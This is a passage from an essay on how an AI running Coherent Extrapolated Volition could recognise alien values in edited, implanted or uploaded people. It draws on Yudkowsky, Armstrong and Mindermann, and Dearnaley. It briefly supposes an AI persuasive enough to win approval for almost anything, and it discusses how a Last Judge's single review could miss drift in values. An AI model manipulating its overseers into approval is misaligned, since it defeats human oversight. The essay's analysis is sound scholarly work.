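A good test would measure both ability and motive. Researchers could switch a memory implant on and off without telling the participants, then compare their recall with how they divided real money between themselves and strangers. If recall rose and fell with the device while the choices stayed the same, the device would have changed ability but not motives. If the choices also changed each time the device was switched, it would be affecting motives directly. If the choices changed slowly and stayed changed after the device was off, the participants might have learned something, and the researchers could check whether the same information persuaded people without implants.

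Such a trial would have to be larger than current ones. Suppose scores on a sympathy test correlate at 0.8 when people take it twice with no intervention in between. A before-and-after study would need about 50 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. With 21 people, it could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. A small trial could miss a fall in sympathy large enough to matter to CEV.

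### Uploaded minds

The deepest change would be to run a mind as software, which is often called uploading or whole-brain emulation. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. They are very far from being able to do this. In 2024 biologists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not show how each neuron behaves.

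Benson-Tilsen thinks an emulation is much more likely to end up with altered values than a person enhanced in other ways. The older regions beneath the cortex play a large part in motivation, and their cells are more varied, so they are harder to model accurately. Engineers would probably fill the gaps in the model with whatever made the emulation work. The emulation might then solve problems as well as the original person but care about different things.

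Once a faithful emulation existed, people could edit it much more freely than a living brain. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested starting with speed, since speeding up every part equally would keep the parts in tune with one another. Another replied that the brain also has to stay synchronized with the outside world, so even a uniform speedup could interfere with learning. Engineers could then remove or add an emotion, making all the matching changes Yudkowsky thought necessary.

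Software also makes mistakes easier to undo, because an emulation can save a backup before each change. Yudkowsky wrote of a failed version "being murdered or suspended to disk" and replaced by an earlier one. A reader replied that losing one day's memories is a wasted day and not a murder. Someone still has to decide that the new version is a failure. If the new version disagrees, a backup helps only if the original person authorized someone else to restore it.

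Copying minds would remove the main biological reason for expecting them to share one design. An edited emulation would pass on all its changes, because copying, unlike sexual reproduction, does not mix one individual's design with another's. If the edited mind and each of its copies made one new copy a day, there would be more than a million of them after 20 days, all with the same changes.

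## How alien values could be recognized in people

Suppose some people born from edited embryos grow up and stop visiting their dying parents. They may know something others don't, for instance that visits frighten the dying. They may have reasoned badly, perhaps by assuming that a recorded message does as much good. They may have thought about death longer than anyone before them and reached a conclusion we would accept if we heard the argument. Or they may not care about their parents, and no fact or argument would change that.

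People have alien values if their values would still conflict with ours after both sides had learned the same facts and reflected in the way each thinks right. An observer who mistakes wisdom for alien values might suppress a moral improvement. One who makes the opposite mistake might let an AI act on wishes that nearly everyone alive today would reject, no matter how much they learned.

### Why people usually treat moral disagreement as error

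Yudkowsky published *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* in August 2008, two months after his essay on psychological unity, in reply to the philosopher Richard Chappell. Yudkowsky had described morality as something like a computation in a person's brain. Chappell objected that, on this view, when Bob calls abortion wrong, he is only reporting that his own morality forbids it. Sally could accept that report and still call abortion permissible, so they would not be contradicting each other.

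Yudkowsky replied that Bob can be wrong about his own morality, because he cannot see everything that follows from it. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of, or confused ideas about consciousness. He may have rejected his Christian upbringing without noticing that it still influences him. If Bob and Sally each expect most humans to agree with them after learning what they know, they are appealing to a standard they share, and at least one of them is mistaken about it.

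It is reasonable to expect other people to share our moral standard because humans have similar minds. Yudkowsky contrasted two people who disagree about morality with two machines, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only pencils. The machines have nothing to argue about. He advised against seeing other people this way, even psychopaths. A psychopath still shares our standard if, once fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others, though Yudkowsky conceded that some might refuse it.

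Whether to presume that someone who rejects a moral rule is mistaken depends on how common alien values are. If one person in 1,000 has alien values and always rejects some moral rule, while other people reject it by mistake 10 percent of the time, someone who rejects the rule has only about a 1 percent chance of having alien values. If a modification has given alien values to half of some group, the chance is 91 percent for a member who rejects the rule. One reader of the essay similarly suggested that genetic engineers might produce people with brains more like those of chimpanzees or dolphins.

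We should drop the presumption only for values that the modification could have affected. If parents redesigned their daughter's capacity for sympathy, we would have a new reason to doubt that she and her neighbors share a standard, but we would not if they had only edited a gene for cholesterol.

Chappell thought that people with different basic values could still truly disagree about what is right. Philosophers have long argued about what moral disagreement implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) begins with the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus, who took such disagreement to show that nothing is good or bad by nature. People can recognize alien values without settling that debate. Even if the paperclip machine is wrong in some ultimate sense, they would still have to deal with it, and no argument could persuade it.

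### The Babyeaters

In 2009 Yudkowsky published *Three Worlds Collide*, a science-fiction novella written partly to illustrate his views on the nature of morality. In its first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human starship meets crystalline aliens who eat most of their own children. A parent may have a hundred children, of whom one survives. They can talk, and they protest while the adults eat them.

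The ship's psychologist traces the aliens' practice of eating their children to their early history. Their ancestors began farming when they were about as intelligent as chimpanzees, and each tribe kept its young together in a pen. Parents gained by adding as many children as they could, but the tribe could not feed them all. Tribes that killed most of the young raised more survivors, so they punished any parent who spared a child. The aliens' honor and friendship later evolved from the emotions that enforced the killing. Their word for "good" literally means to eat children, and they use the same symbol for "wrong" and "mercy."

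The Babyeaters are a clear case because the story rules out explanations other than alien values. Killing their children once prevented starvation, but they now have the technology to limit births and choose not to use it. They reason well enough to have developed science, probability theory and starships. They love their children, and regard overcoming that love as a holy sacrifice. When a crew member wonders whether humans could convince them that they are wrong, the officer responsible for the crew's sanity doubts that persuasion works that way.

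The story suggests examining a strange practice by removing the circumstances that made it useful and seeing whether people still want it. Humans also keep some customs out of habit, so it matters whether they have seriously considered stopping.

Alien values would be harder to recognize in real cases than in Yudkowsky's story. When a reader objected that the baby-eating aliens were unlikely to evolve, Yudkowsky admitted that he had needed them for the story and invented the explanation afterwards. The crew in the story also receives an enormous archive of texts and films that the aliens made for one another, whereas someone who suspected a modified neighbor of having alien values would mostly have to rely on what the neighbor did and said.

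### Why behavior cannot settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that even a complete record of someone's behavior does not reveal her values. They divided a person into two parts. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation by how much she values it. The planner, p, turns those values into behavior and includes all her skill, biases and false beliefs. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer can see only π but wants to know R.

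A small example shows the difficulty. Mara passes a crying child and can help or walk on. She prefers one of these options and has one of four planners.

| Mara's planner | If she prefers to help | If she prefers to walk on |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she prefers | Helps | Walks on |
| Does the opposite | Walks on | Helps |
| Always helps | Helps | Helps |
| Always walks on | Walks on | Walks on |

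Mara walks on. Four of the eight combinations in the table predict this, two in each column. If the observer began by treating all four planners as equally likely, he has learned nothing about her preferences from her behavior.

Watching a person in more situations doesn't help identify her preferences. If she faces three choices between two options each, there are eight possible sets of preferences and 16,777,216 (8⁸) possible planners, or rules for turning preferences into choices. A complete record of her choices fits each of the eight sets equally well, because for each set, 2,097,152 (8⁷) planners would produce that record.

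Any values can produce any behavior, if only through a planner that ignores the values. Reversing both the planner and the values also leaves behavior unchanged. Given a planner p and values R, let −p be the planner that does with any values what p would do with their opposite. Then −p applied to −R produces the same behavior as p applied to R. Someone who skillfully pursues kindness therefore acts just like someone who wants cruelty and is as bad as possible at achieving it.

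Scientists usually choose the simplest of such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the values. Reversing both adds almost nothing to that length. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that Mara values nothing and just behaves as she does.

The correct explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects the person. For example, people will offer more for an item after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the correct explanation is probably longer, but did not prove it.

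The result makes it particularly hard to identify the values of modified people. Suppose Mara used to help crying children but began to walk past them after brain surgery. The surgery may have given her new values, which she now pursues competently, or it may have left her values unchanged but made her unable to act on them. Her behavior fits both explanations. Doctors readily choose the second when a patient starts gambling while taking a Parkinson's drug, partly because the gambling fades when the patient stops taking it, but that evidence isn't available when a change is permanent.

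Armstrong and Mindermann defined overriding someone's values as putting her in a situation where she acts badly by those values. They noted that this definition has no natural baseline, because even leaving a person less than perfectly rational would count as overriding her values. The definition therefore needs a further standard to distinguish damage from ordinary human weakness.

### What interpreters have to share

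People judge one another's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that humans must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They called these "normative assumptions" and argued that nobody can derive them from observation alone.

One such assumption is enough in Mara's case. An observer might be 90 percent confident that she does what she prefers, and divide the other 10 percent equally among the remaining planners. Seeing her walk on would then raise the probability that she prefers to walk on from 50 to 93 percent.

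That confidence is reasonable when the person observed is an ordinary human, because the observer has a similar mind and knows roughly how his own wishes lead to actions. It is less reliable across cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cited research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. If engineers have changed how Mara's wishes lead to her actions, the observer has little basis for being 90 percent confident. People with modified minds might misread us in the same way.

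Looking inside a person's mind can help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, having concluded from his confidence that he has the winning pair. Someone who could read her thought process could see whether she had calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behavior.

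A brain scan can reveal alien values only if the people reading it know what activity in each part of that brain means. Neuroscientists learn this mainly by studying other people's brains. If activity in some region usually accompanies sympathy, they can take it as a sign of sympathy in the next person they scan. In a redesigned brain, the same region might do something else, so a record of what the engineers had changed would be more useful than a scan. Software minds might be the easiest to check, because their designers could compare the edited version with the original.

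The philosopher Donald Davidson had already made a similar argument about language. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he imagined a friend who sees a ketch, a type of sailing boat, and admires the "yawl," a slightly different type. The friend may have misjudged the position of a mast, or may use "yawl" to mean a ketch. What he says depends on both his beliefs and the meanings of his words, so a listener has to assume something about one to work out the other. Davidson argued that we can understand people only by assuming that they are right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. He later argued that we can likewise attribute desires to others only by supposing that they value much of what we value.

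If Davidson is right, nobody could recognize a person whose values were alien in every respect, because nobody could work out what that person wanted. We could recognize alien values only against a background of agreement, such as the love, honor and friendship that the Babyeaters share with us. The argument does not establish how much agreement is necessary. People might understand one another well because they agree about food, pain and the weather, and still have terrible conflicts over how to treat children.

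Interpreting others charitably can also hide a difference in values. In their first message, the aliens point out that the humans have not attacked, and continue "THEREFORE YOU EAT BABIES." This is a compliment, but the crew can't make sense of it. The aliens may have believed it, because in their experience everyone who behaves decently eats children. Humans could make the same mistake about modified people. They would grow up speaking our languages, so when they called an act "kind," we would assume they meant what we mean.

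### Wishes that nobody can understand yet

An AI running CEV might extrapolate people so far that their present selves would find the resulting wishes, in Yudkowsky's words, "blankly incomprehensible." Failing to understand a wish doesn't show that it is alien, since we might also fail to understand a wise one. Nor can we rule out that a wish is alien because we understand it, since the human crew in Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide" understand the alien Babyeaters fairly well.

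Horror is an equally poor guide to whether someone's values are alien. Yudkowsky asked how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. Even most opponents of slavery would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. He thought that even a very good future was guaranteed to horrify us in some way.

Yudkowsky's measures of spread and muddle don't identify alien values either. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have little of either, because its goal is predictable and consistent. An AI that shuts down when human wishes become too chaotic would have no reason to do so if they became monstrous but stayed clear and stable.

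Yudkowsky made it easier for remote future selves to forbid things, such as destroying cheesecakes, than to demand them. This limits what alien values could achieve through commands, but an alien objection would count as much as a wise one. Remote selves with alien values could block a cure for a disease for reasons no living person could assess. They could also choose one of ten possible policies by vetoing the other nine. If everyone's extrapolated self had lost all sympathy, none would object to the loss. People's present wishes would count against losing sympathy, but Yudkowsky wanted a future self's predictable horror to be able to outweigh a present decision.

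The Last Judge, who would review the predicted outcome, might also catch alien values. Yudkowsky thought this person should be tolerant and broad-minded, to avoid rejecting a good future just because it was strange, but that tolerance would also make the judge more likely to accept a future shaped by alien values.

If one outcome in ten were alien, and the judge rejected 90 percent of the alien outcomes and half of the good ones, only about 2 percent of the approved outcomes would be alien, but about 83 percent of the rejected outcomes would be good. A more tolerant judge would reject fewer good outcomes and approve more alien ones.

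Yudkowsky illustrated how hard the decision could be with an AI that followed each individual's own wishes. It might turn babies into highly capable "super-infants," because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. The judge would see grieving parents and read sophisticated philosophical defenses of the change. Yudkowsky thought doing this to infants would be wrong, but he did not expect to answer ten such questions correctly.

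The Last Judge would also look only once, before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion, so he would miss any later drift in values, including drift from the feedback between an AI and human values that worries Dearnaley. A judge from a population whose values had already changed might approve of an outcome because his own values had changed in the same way.

### Approval by earlier people and at each step

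People who lived before a change, or who declined it, could decide whether its results were acceptable. They could notice slow drift because their own standards would not have changed with everyone else's. But they would also reject much real progress. Yudkowsky once wrote that a strategy for safe AI should be one that would have turned out well even if Archimedes had built the AI. If the ancient Greeks had held a permanent veto over later morality, slavery might still be legal.

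A better version would give the earlier people the relevant facts and arguments before asking for their approval. A slaveholder from 1800 who learned enough might come to accept abolition, but it is harder to imagine arguments that would persuade many humans to eat their children. However, an AI would have to choose which arguments to present and in what order, and a sufficiently persuasive AI might win approval for almost anything. The AI could argue both sides as well as possible, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

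The alternative is to require each version of a person to approve the next. This allows moral growth, since nobody has to judge a distant successor. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagined how this could go wrong for him. Wanting to be more altruistic, he becomes someone who cares more about other people. That person extends his concern to animals, and later versions extend it to all living things and then to everything that exists, including rocks. The last version sees that animals kill one another and damage rocks, and decides to destroy all life.

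One reader imagined a human showing this sequence to a young AI as an example of what CEV should not do. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The human can't say, and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI then asks for a rule to tell which upgrades are safe, and he can't answer that either.

Small losses can also add up even when no single step is alarming, as in the earlier example where each generation changed 5 percent of its values until hardly any of the original ones remained. That example is only an illustration, because values do not come in equal units and people can recover ones they have lost.

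A limit measured from the starting point would catch this kind of loss. If at least 60 percent of the original values had to remain, the limit would rule out the tenth generation's change, which would leave 59.9 percent. But any such limit is arbitrary, and it might prevent an improvement.

### Comparing extrapolated volitions

An AI that had extrapolated everyone's wishes could check whether people fell into separate clusters. Two dense clusters with almost nobody between them might indicate two kinds of mind. But people with the same kind of mind could also end up in different clusters if the outcome of reflection depended on which arguments they heard first.

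To find out, the AI could extrapolate each person 100 times, presenting the same information in a different order each time. If Ann ended up in the first group 60 times and the second 40 times, the gap between the groups would not reflect a difference in basic values, at least for her. If modified people almost always ended up in the second group, and unmodified people with a similar upbringing almost never did, the modification would probably be the cause.

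Clusters do not show which group has the alien values. In the Babyeaters' own fiction, the monsters are the species that refuse to eat their children. If everyone had undergone the same change, there would be only one cluster, and only a comparison with earlier people could reveal the change.

The simplest way to measure how far apart two people's values are is to have both rank the same outcomes and count the pairs they order differently. This count can be misleading because it gives every disagreement the same weight. Five outcomes make ten pairs, and two people could agree on nine of them but differ on whether anyone may create and torture conscious beings.

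A more informative measure would be how much each person would lose if the other got their way. Armstrong and Mindermann use "regret" for the difference between the best result by someone's values and the actual one. In the earlier example, Ann cares mostly about liberty and Ben cares mostly about comfort. Ann would lose 3.6 of her 7.8 points if Ben got his way, and all 7.8 in a world of paperclips with no liberty or comfort. By this measure, Ben's values are much closer to hers than the paperclip machine's are.

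Regret can also make similar people look alien to each other. Two men with identical minds who want the same house would each lose a great deal if the other got it. An AI could correct for this by checking whether each man would make the other's choices in the other's place. If so, they are ordinary rivals. By contrast, we would still find eating children unacceptable if we exchanged places with a Babyeater.

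To make any of these comparisons, the AI must first work out what people value, which requires normative assumptions that are correct for both ordinary and modified minds. If it used ordinary human assumptions to interpret modified people, those assumptions might produce reassuring similarities that don't exist.

### What questionnaires could detect

Psychologists can test whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in two groups, a property they call measurement invariance. In the usual model, a person's answer to each question is the sum of a starting level, the trait's strength times a weight, and random error. The weight shows how closely the question tracks the trait.

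Researchers first check whether the same questions go together in both groups, then whether the weights match, and then whether the starting levels match. Suppose one question about sympathy asks how often people cry at sad films. Its weight is 0.5 in both groups, but its starting level is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. People with a sympathy of 4 would then give an average answer of 3 in the first group and 4 in the second. A researcher who ignored this difference would mistake the second group's greater readiness to cry for greater sympathy.

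Ordinary human groups often fail the last check. Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Shalom Schwartz (2008) examined the European Social Survey's questions about values in 20 countries. The questions grouped together in similar ways and had similar weights across countries, but researchers could compare average scores only among some of the countries. A difference in starting levels is therefore not a sign of alien values.

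Failing the first check would be more worrying. In most people, answers to questions about pitying strangers, comforting friends and regretting harm should correlate. If they correlated in unmodified people but not in modified ones, the modification might have broken the mechanism that links these tendencies. Before concluding this, researchers would have to rule out ordinary causes, such as unclear wording.

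Passing all the checks would be weaker evidence, because people with alien values could learn to give the usual answers. A questionnaire also records only what people value now. Two groups could give matching answers today and still want incompatible futures after long reflection.

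## Whose wishes to extrapolate if people change first

Suppose that before anyone can build an AI fit to carry out CEV, a tenth of humanity has edited genes, thousands of people have implants that affect their motives, and a few minds run as software. The AI cannot settle whose wishes should count by asking everyone, because someone must first define who "everyone" includes. The programmers therefore have to choose a starting population, and in the 2004 proposal that population then decides whether to admit anyone else.

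### Everyone alive when the AI starts

The simplest rule is to extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive on the day the AI starts, modified or not, so that nobody has to judge whose mind is human enough. The Arbital entry defends the living population as a Schelling point, a choice people can settle on because it stands out. It leaves out the dead because they cannot object or withdraw their support. It includes young children, uncontacted tribes and any frozen patients whom doctors might revive. These groups have no power, but they will live in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might take offense if it ignored them.

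Modified people will live in that future too, and can object more effectively than infants can. If many AI researchers had enhanced brains, excluding them would give them a good reason to build a rival AI.

A commenter on the entry doubted that giving every living person an equal vote is such an obvious choice. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist might count every human who ever lived, and a parent of many children might count future generations. The commenter argued that if the aim is to prevent a fight, the AI should give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator.

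The main objection to counting new minds is that people could gain votes by creating them. If a software mind and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber humanity after 33 days. The programmers could make the copies share one vote, but copies that had lived apart for years might differ as much as siblings do, and each would have almost no say. That rule also fails for minds designed from scratch, since they aren't copies of anyone. Because CEV counts strength of feeling, a builder might be able to sway the result with only a few minds that cared enormously about what the builder wanted.

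Including only biological humans in the extrapolation would slow efforts to engineer votes but not stop them. A government that edited its citizens' children for loyalty would gain loyal votes within a generation, even if its population stayed the same size.

### A population fixed at a date

Arbital's phrase "currently existing humans" also allows a cutoff before the AI starts. Suppose the programmers list everyone alive at the end of 2026, and the AI starts in 2060. Minds made in between have no vote, so nobody gains votes by making them. But someone could still alter the people on the list. To keep those changes from affecting the result, the programmers would have to use a record of what those people were like in 2026, and nobody can yet record a mind in enough detail.

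An early cutoff also favors one generation. On current population projections, roughly two-fifths of the people alive in 2060 would be too young to be on the list. The Arbital entry's reason for leaving out the dead is a reason to include these people, who could protest and would have to live with the result.

Yudkowsky accepted that some key decisions rightly belong to the people alive now, because everything later will grow from them. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition might impose a permanent bill of rights on every later system, whether or not people changed their minds. In that case the extrapolated population would choose to bind its descendants, whereas with an early cutoff the programmers would make that choice for it.

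One compromise would set the cutoff only a few years before the extrapolation starts, on a date nobody could predict. This would discourage people from mass-producing voters, and an exception for children conceived in the ordinary way would leave few people out. The cutoff would do nothing about changes that had spread before it.

### An idealized generic human

Yudkowsky suggested that if the programmers or a Last Judge rejected the first result, the programmers might instead extrapolate "an idealized generic human". He listed variants, including a generic human with an initial push toward altruism and an imaginary civilization of very nice, genetically diverse people.

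The fallback of extrapolating a generic human has a clear advantage if the population has been altered. The AI uses a description of a human instead of the existing population, so nobody can change the result by creating new minds or altering other people. Psychological unity makes such a description possible, because the generic human could have all the shared mechanisms at average settings.

But the programmers would have to write the description, and both adjectives leave them choices. To define a "generic" human, they would have to decide which people to sample. If half of humanity were five standard deviations more competitive than the rest, the overall average would lie 2.5 standard deviations from the center of each group. Fewer than 1 percent of either group would reach it, so the generic human would resemble hardly anyone. Sampling people from before the change avoids this, but the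 programmers would again have to choose a date. Beliefs are even harder to average because some, such as Islam and atheism, have no midpoint.

The word "idealized" leaves even more to the programmers, because a devout programmer and a utilitarian one would improve the generic human in different ways. Yudkowsky saw this danger and would allow about three attempts in all. Choosing among three results gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits. But the number of bits doesn't reflect how much the options differ. Whether to give the generic human average or greatly increased sympathy is a one-bit choice, and it could determine the outcome.

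Elsewhere in the same text, Yudkowsky rejected the similar idea of telling the AI to look for leaders who met the programmers' own standard of wisdom and kindness. He wrote that the programmers would then be "taking over the world by proxy". An idealized generic human comes close to being such a leader.

### Minds that have to grow up first

Some people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease may lack the complex wishes needed to want what others would call rescue, just as infants do not wish to become adults. Yudkowsky imagined that humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside that range to grow into it. Under such a rule, a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding how to develop further. He treated the question of whether an older mind could choose to become six again as separate.

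If the AI applied this rule to modified adults, it would judge them by how their minds work, whatever their origin. Someone with an implant that only improved memory would pass, but someone who could not feel sympathy might not. The AI could then add sympathy to its model of that person before extrapolating, without changing the person's brain.

The comparison with infants fails because most infants develop an ordinary adult mind if they get ordinary care, so growing up has a definite direction. A modified adult has already grown up. If a drug or stimulator caused the change, the AI could model the person without it, much as the Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease chose his treatment while his stimulator was off. But a woman whose parents edited her as an embryo has no earlier self to model, so if the AI "restored" her sympathy, it would be extrapolating the wishes of someone who never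 existed.

The rule also depends on who is in the majority. Yudkowsky expected that 95 percent of people might want infants to grow into human adults, even if the infants' own extrapolated wishes did not require it. An enhanced majority might see today's adults as we see six-year-olds and require them to grow too. People could define the acceptable range before enhancement became common, but they would be judging minds they had never met.

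### Dearnaley's remedies for drift

Dearnaley looked for ways to stop an AI from following people's values wherever they drifted. His first rule, which few would dispute, was that the AI should ignore changes in values that someone produced through addiction, trauma or lies. Beyond that, he found no clear line between natural and altered values, because every upbringing shapes a child. The most natural upbringing might be in a Stone Age band of hunter-gatherers, but such bands had different cultures, and none had views about technologies such as brain implants.

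One of his remedies is a penalty for distance from earlier values. The AI would score each policy as

score = S − λD

where S is how well the policy satisfies people, D is the distance between the values they end up with and the values people held just before superintelligence, and λ sets how much distance matters. D could be the share of moral questions, weighted by importance, that the two sets of values answer differently. Suppose one policy satisfies people at 80 points out of 100 and shifts their values by 0.05. Another gives them simpler values that are easier to satisfy, so it scores 95 points but shifts their values by 0.40. The AI will choose the first policy only if λ is above about 43. Dearnaley had no method for choosing λ, and he expected that finding one would mean simulating future cultures, which is probably impossible.

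Like a veto by earlier people, the penalty counts moral progress as a loss. Dearnaley considered using the average values of everyone who has ever lived, about one in 14 of whom is alive today. That would favor the present less, but it would give more weight to old prejudices and require the AI to infer the values of people who lived as long ago as the last ice age.

His second remedy is to average over many possible histories. The AI would start from the world just before superintelligence, make many small random changes, and predict how each version would develop. It would discard histories in which humanity died out or lost control of its future. The people in each remaining history would then rank all the outcomes. Most would rank their own outcome first, but these votes would cancel out, so an outcome that many others respected would do well. Herodotus describes a similar vote after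 the battle of Salamis, in which each Greek commander named himself the most deserving and most put Themistocles second.

Averaging over many possible histories avoids treating the one that happens as the standard. Dearnaley also thought it might be easier to predict the spread of many histories than the course of one, just as climate is easier to predict than weather. But if people in most of the histories adopted the same rule, they would steer toward one another, and their agreement would no longer be independent evidence, so the AI would have to assume that nobody else was using the rule. The histories would also all start from today's world, so a mistake that everyone makes now could survive in most of them.

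The third remedy is to anchor the AI to inherited human values, as Dearnaley does in his tentative final proposal, "evolved-values learning". The AI would follow the values people held at the time. When those values left it a choice, it would favor what human instincts approve of, such as happy children, kittens and gardens. An engineered change in values would count only if the resulting people could live with Stone Age technology in some natural habitat at least as successfully as an evolved population could. Otherwise the AI would use the values they would have had without the change. Changes made so that people could live as marine mammals might count, but changes that came from brain implants almost never would.

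Dearnaley applied this test to his two examples. Engineering away psychopathy fails, because psychopaths could evolve again and exploit a trusting population, so the AI would have to keep counting the wishes of the people who would have been psychopaths, even when none existed. The limit on dehumanizing enemies passes, because groups with it should be able to compete successfully against groups without it.

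The proposal gives the AI a standard that people cannot change just by editing themselves, and it favors a population that could rebuild after a catastrophe. But success in the Stone Age is a poor test of values. Suppose engineers removed people's hostility to strangers. In Bowles and Gintis's model of human evolution, such people would lose out to more hostile groups, so the AI would probably disregard the change. If engineers instead made people more ruthless toward outsiders, and those people conquered their neighbors, the AI would count their ruthlessness in full. Fred, who hoped to be free of hatred, would want the AI to count the first change and disregard the second.

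The test also makes the AI represent people who do not exist in place of those who do. A woman born without a capacity for cruelty would have to share influence over the future with the crueler woman she might have been. Values that changed through culture alone would still pass, however large the change, because the test uses the instincts only to break ties.

### Whether unlike descendants need resisting

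All these remedies assume that people have reason to stop their successors from becoming too different. The economist Robin Hanson challenged this assumption in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He restated one of their arguments as the claim that knowing how selection or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want in new conditions. As his title suggests, this reasoning makes every kind of change a threat to human values, including change in our biological descendants. Hanson has also argued that culture already allows humans to hold a very wide range of values, so genetic engineering and software minds would extend an old process. If so, people who are comfortable with how human values may change over the next thousand years of ordinary history would need a special reason to fear modified heirs.

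They could also become more uneasy about how values ordinarily change over history. A reply in the discussion of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out that earlier humans do not endorse the drift that replaces their values. If our descendants, left unguided, would build a future we would find worthless, we have a reason to guide them as well as the machines. Hanson's argument is stronger as an objection to singling out modified people than as a case for accepting whatever they come to want.

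A forum post, *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, takes nearly the opposite position, valuing other beings' experiences only to the extent that they resemble human ones. Otherwise, its author argues, a machine that satisfied its desire for paperclips would have to count as happy. A commenter replied that by the same rule, a species without humor or love would dismiss both if someone invented them. The reply shows that similarity to ourselves is an unreliable guide to value, but it doesn't offer a better one.

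Philosophers have debated the standing of enhanced people more directly. Julian Savulescu argued in 2009 that what a being is like matters morally, and that belonging to the human species does not matter in itself. He thought people might even have reason to create much better beings instead of continuing the human line. Allen Buchanan argued in the same year that moral status has a threshold. Anyone who can give and respond to moral reasons meets it, and greater ability does not raise a person's status further. He was more concerned that a society designed for very able people might deny everyone else some rights, as adults do with children.

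Buchanan's view supports giving modified people the same weight as everyone else and no more. But equal moral status does not guarantee that someone's values are safe to extrapolate. The Babyeaters can give reasons and keep promises, so they would probably pass his threshold for equal moral status, but few people would give them an equal vote on the treatment of human children.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), based equal rights on a shared human nature. He called its essence "Factor X", meaning the whole combination of typical human qualities rather than any single one. He feared that if biotechnology gave people different natures, they would lose the basis for treating one another as equals. Buchanan replied to arguments of this kind that human nature includes bad traits as well as good ones, and that people could change the bad ones while keeping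 the capacities on which rights depend. Buchanan's moral argument is better, but Fukuyama's fear is more plausible as a prediction, because people who know that others have different kinds of minds may look for reasons to exclude them.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a child can criticize and rebel against an upbringing but can't answer back to a genetic plan. She may therefore not see herself as the sole author of her own life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. This objection applies strongly to CEV, since parents who chose a daughter's motives would put some of their own wishes into her extrapolated ones. Yet excluding her from CEV would punish her for what they did. Habermas's argument is a good reason to forbid people from designing children's motives, but not to exclude those who have already been designed.

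### Extrapolating every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), Adrià Moret proposed extrapolating the wishes of every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. This would include animals, any sentient software and modified people, because inclusion would no longer depend on shared human design.

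Moret compared CEV to an AI that extrapolated the wishes of only the chief executive of the company that built it, or of only men. After long reflection, the men might want to treat women fairly, but women would be foolish to rely on that. Animals and software minds are in the same position under CEV, and the history of factory farming gives less reason to expect that they would be treated fairly. The number of animals and software minds affected could be enormous, because people might take wild animals to other planets or run simulations full of suffering minds.

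The Arbital entry replies that if animals ought to have a say, extrapolated humans can give them one later, while including them from the start might make a mistake permanent. It adds that extrapolated animals might want something terrible, such as to rule as god-emperors over other suffering animals. Moret answered that uncertainty is a reason to include animals, since they could suffer badly if humans turned out not to care. In a later comment, Moret added that the AI would follow what animals would want after reflection, not what they want now.

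It is unclear what reflection would mean for many animals. Moret noted that humans also lack the abilities needed to work out their own extrapolated wishes. But most humans have some idea of how they would like to improve, which can guide the extrapolation. A chicken has no such idea, so whoever programmed its improvement would largely determine its vote. About three chickens are alive for every human, so with equal votes chickens alone could outvote humanity.

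Moret addressed the creation of new minds to sway the outcome. If the AI tried to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, it could fill the world with minds that were easy to please. He would have it consult only the beings that exist before each decision, and add new ones when they come into existence. He expected the existing population, knowing this rule, to refuse to create minds that would take over. The rule restrains the AI once it is running, but doesn't address minds that someone created beforehand. A majority might also want to create more beings who agree with it. If 51 of 100 beings could approve the creation of 100 others who agreed with them, their share would rise from 51 to 75.5 percent.

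### Enhancement, the AI or a record first

People could avoid some of these problems by delaying enhancement until the AI had extrapolated the wishes of a population much like today's. A general delay would hold back treatments for disease and the emergence of more capable researchers who might make AI safe. Delaying only changes aimed at motives would do less harm, but it would be hard to enforce across countries, and values would keep changing through culture.

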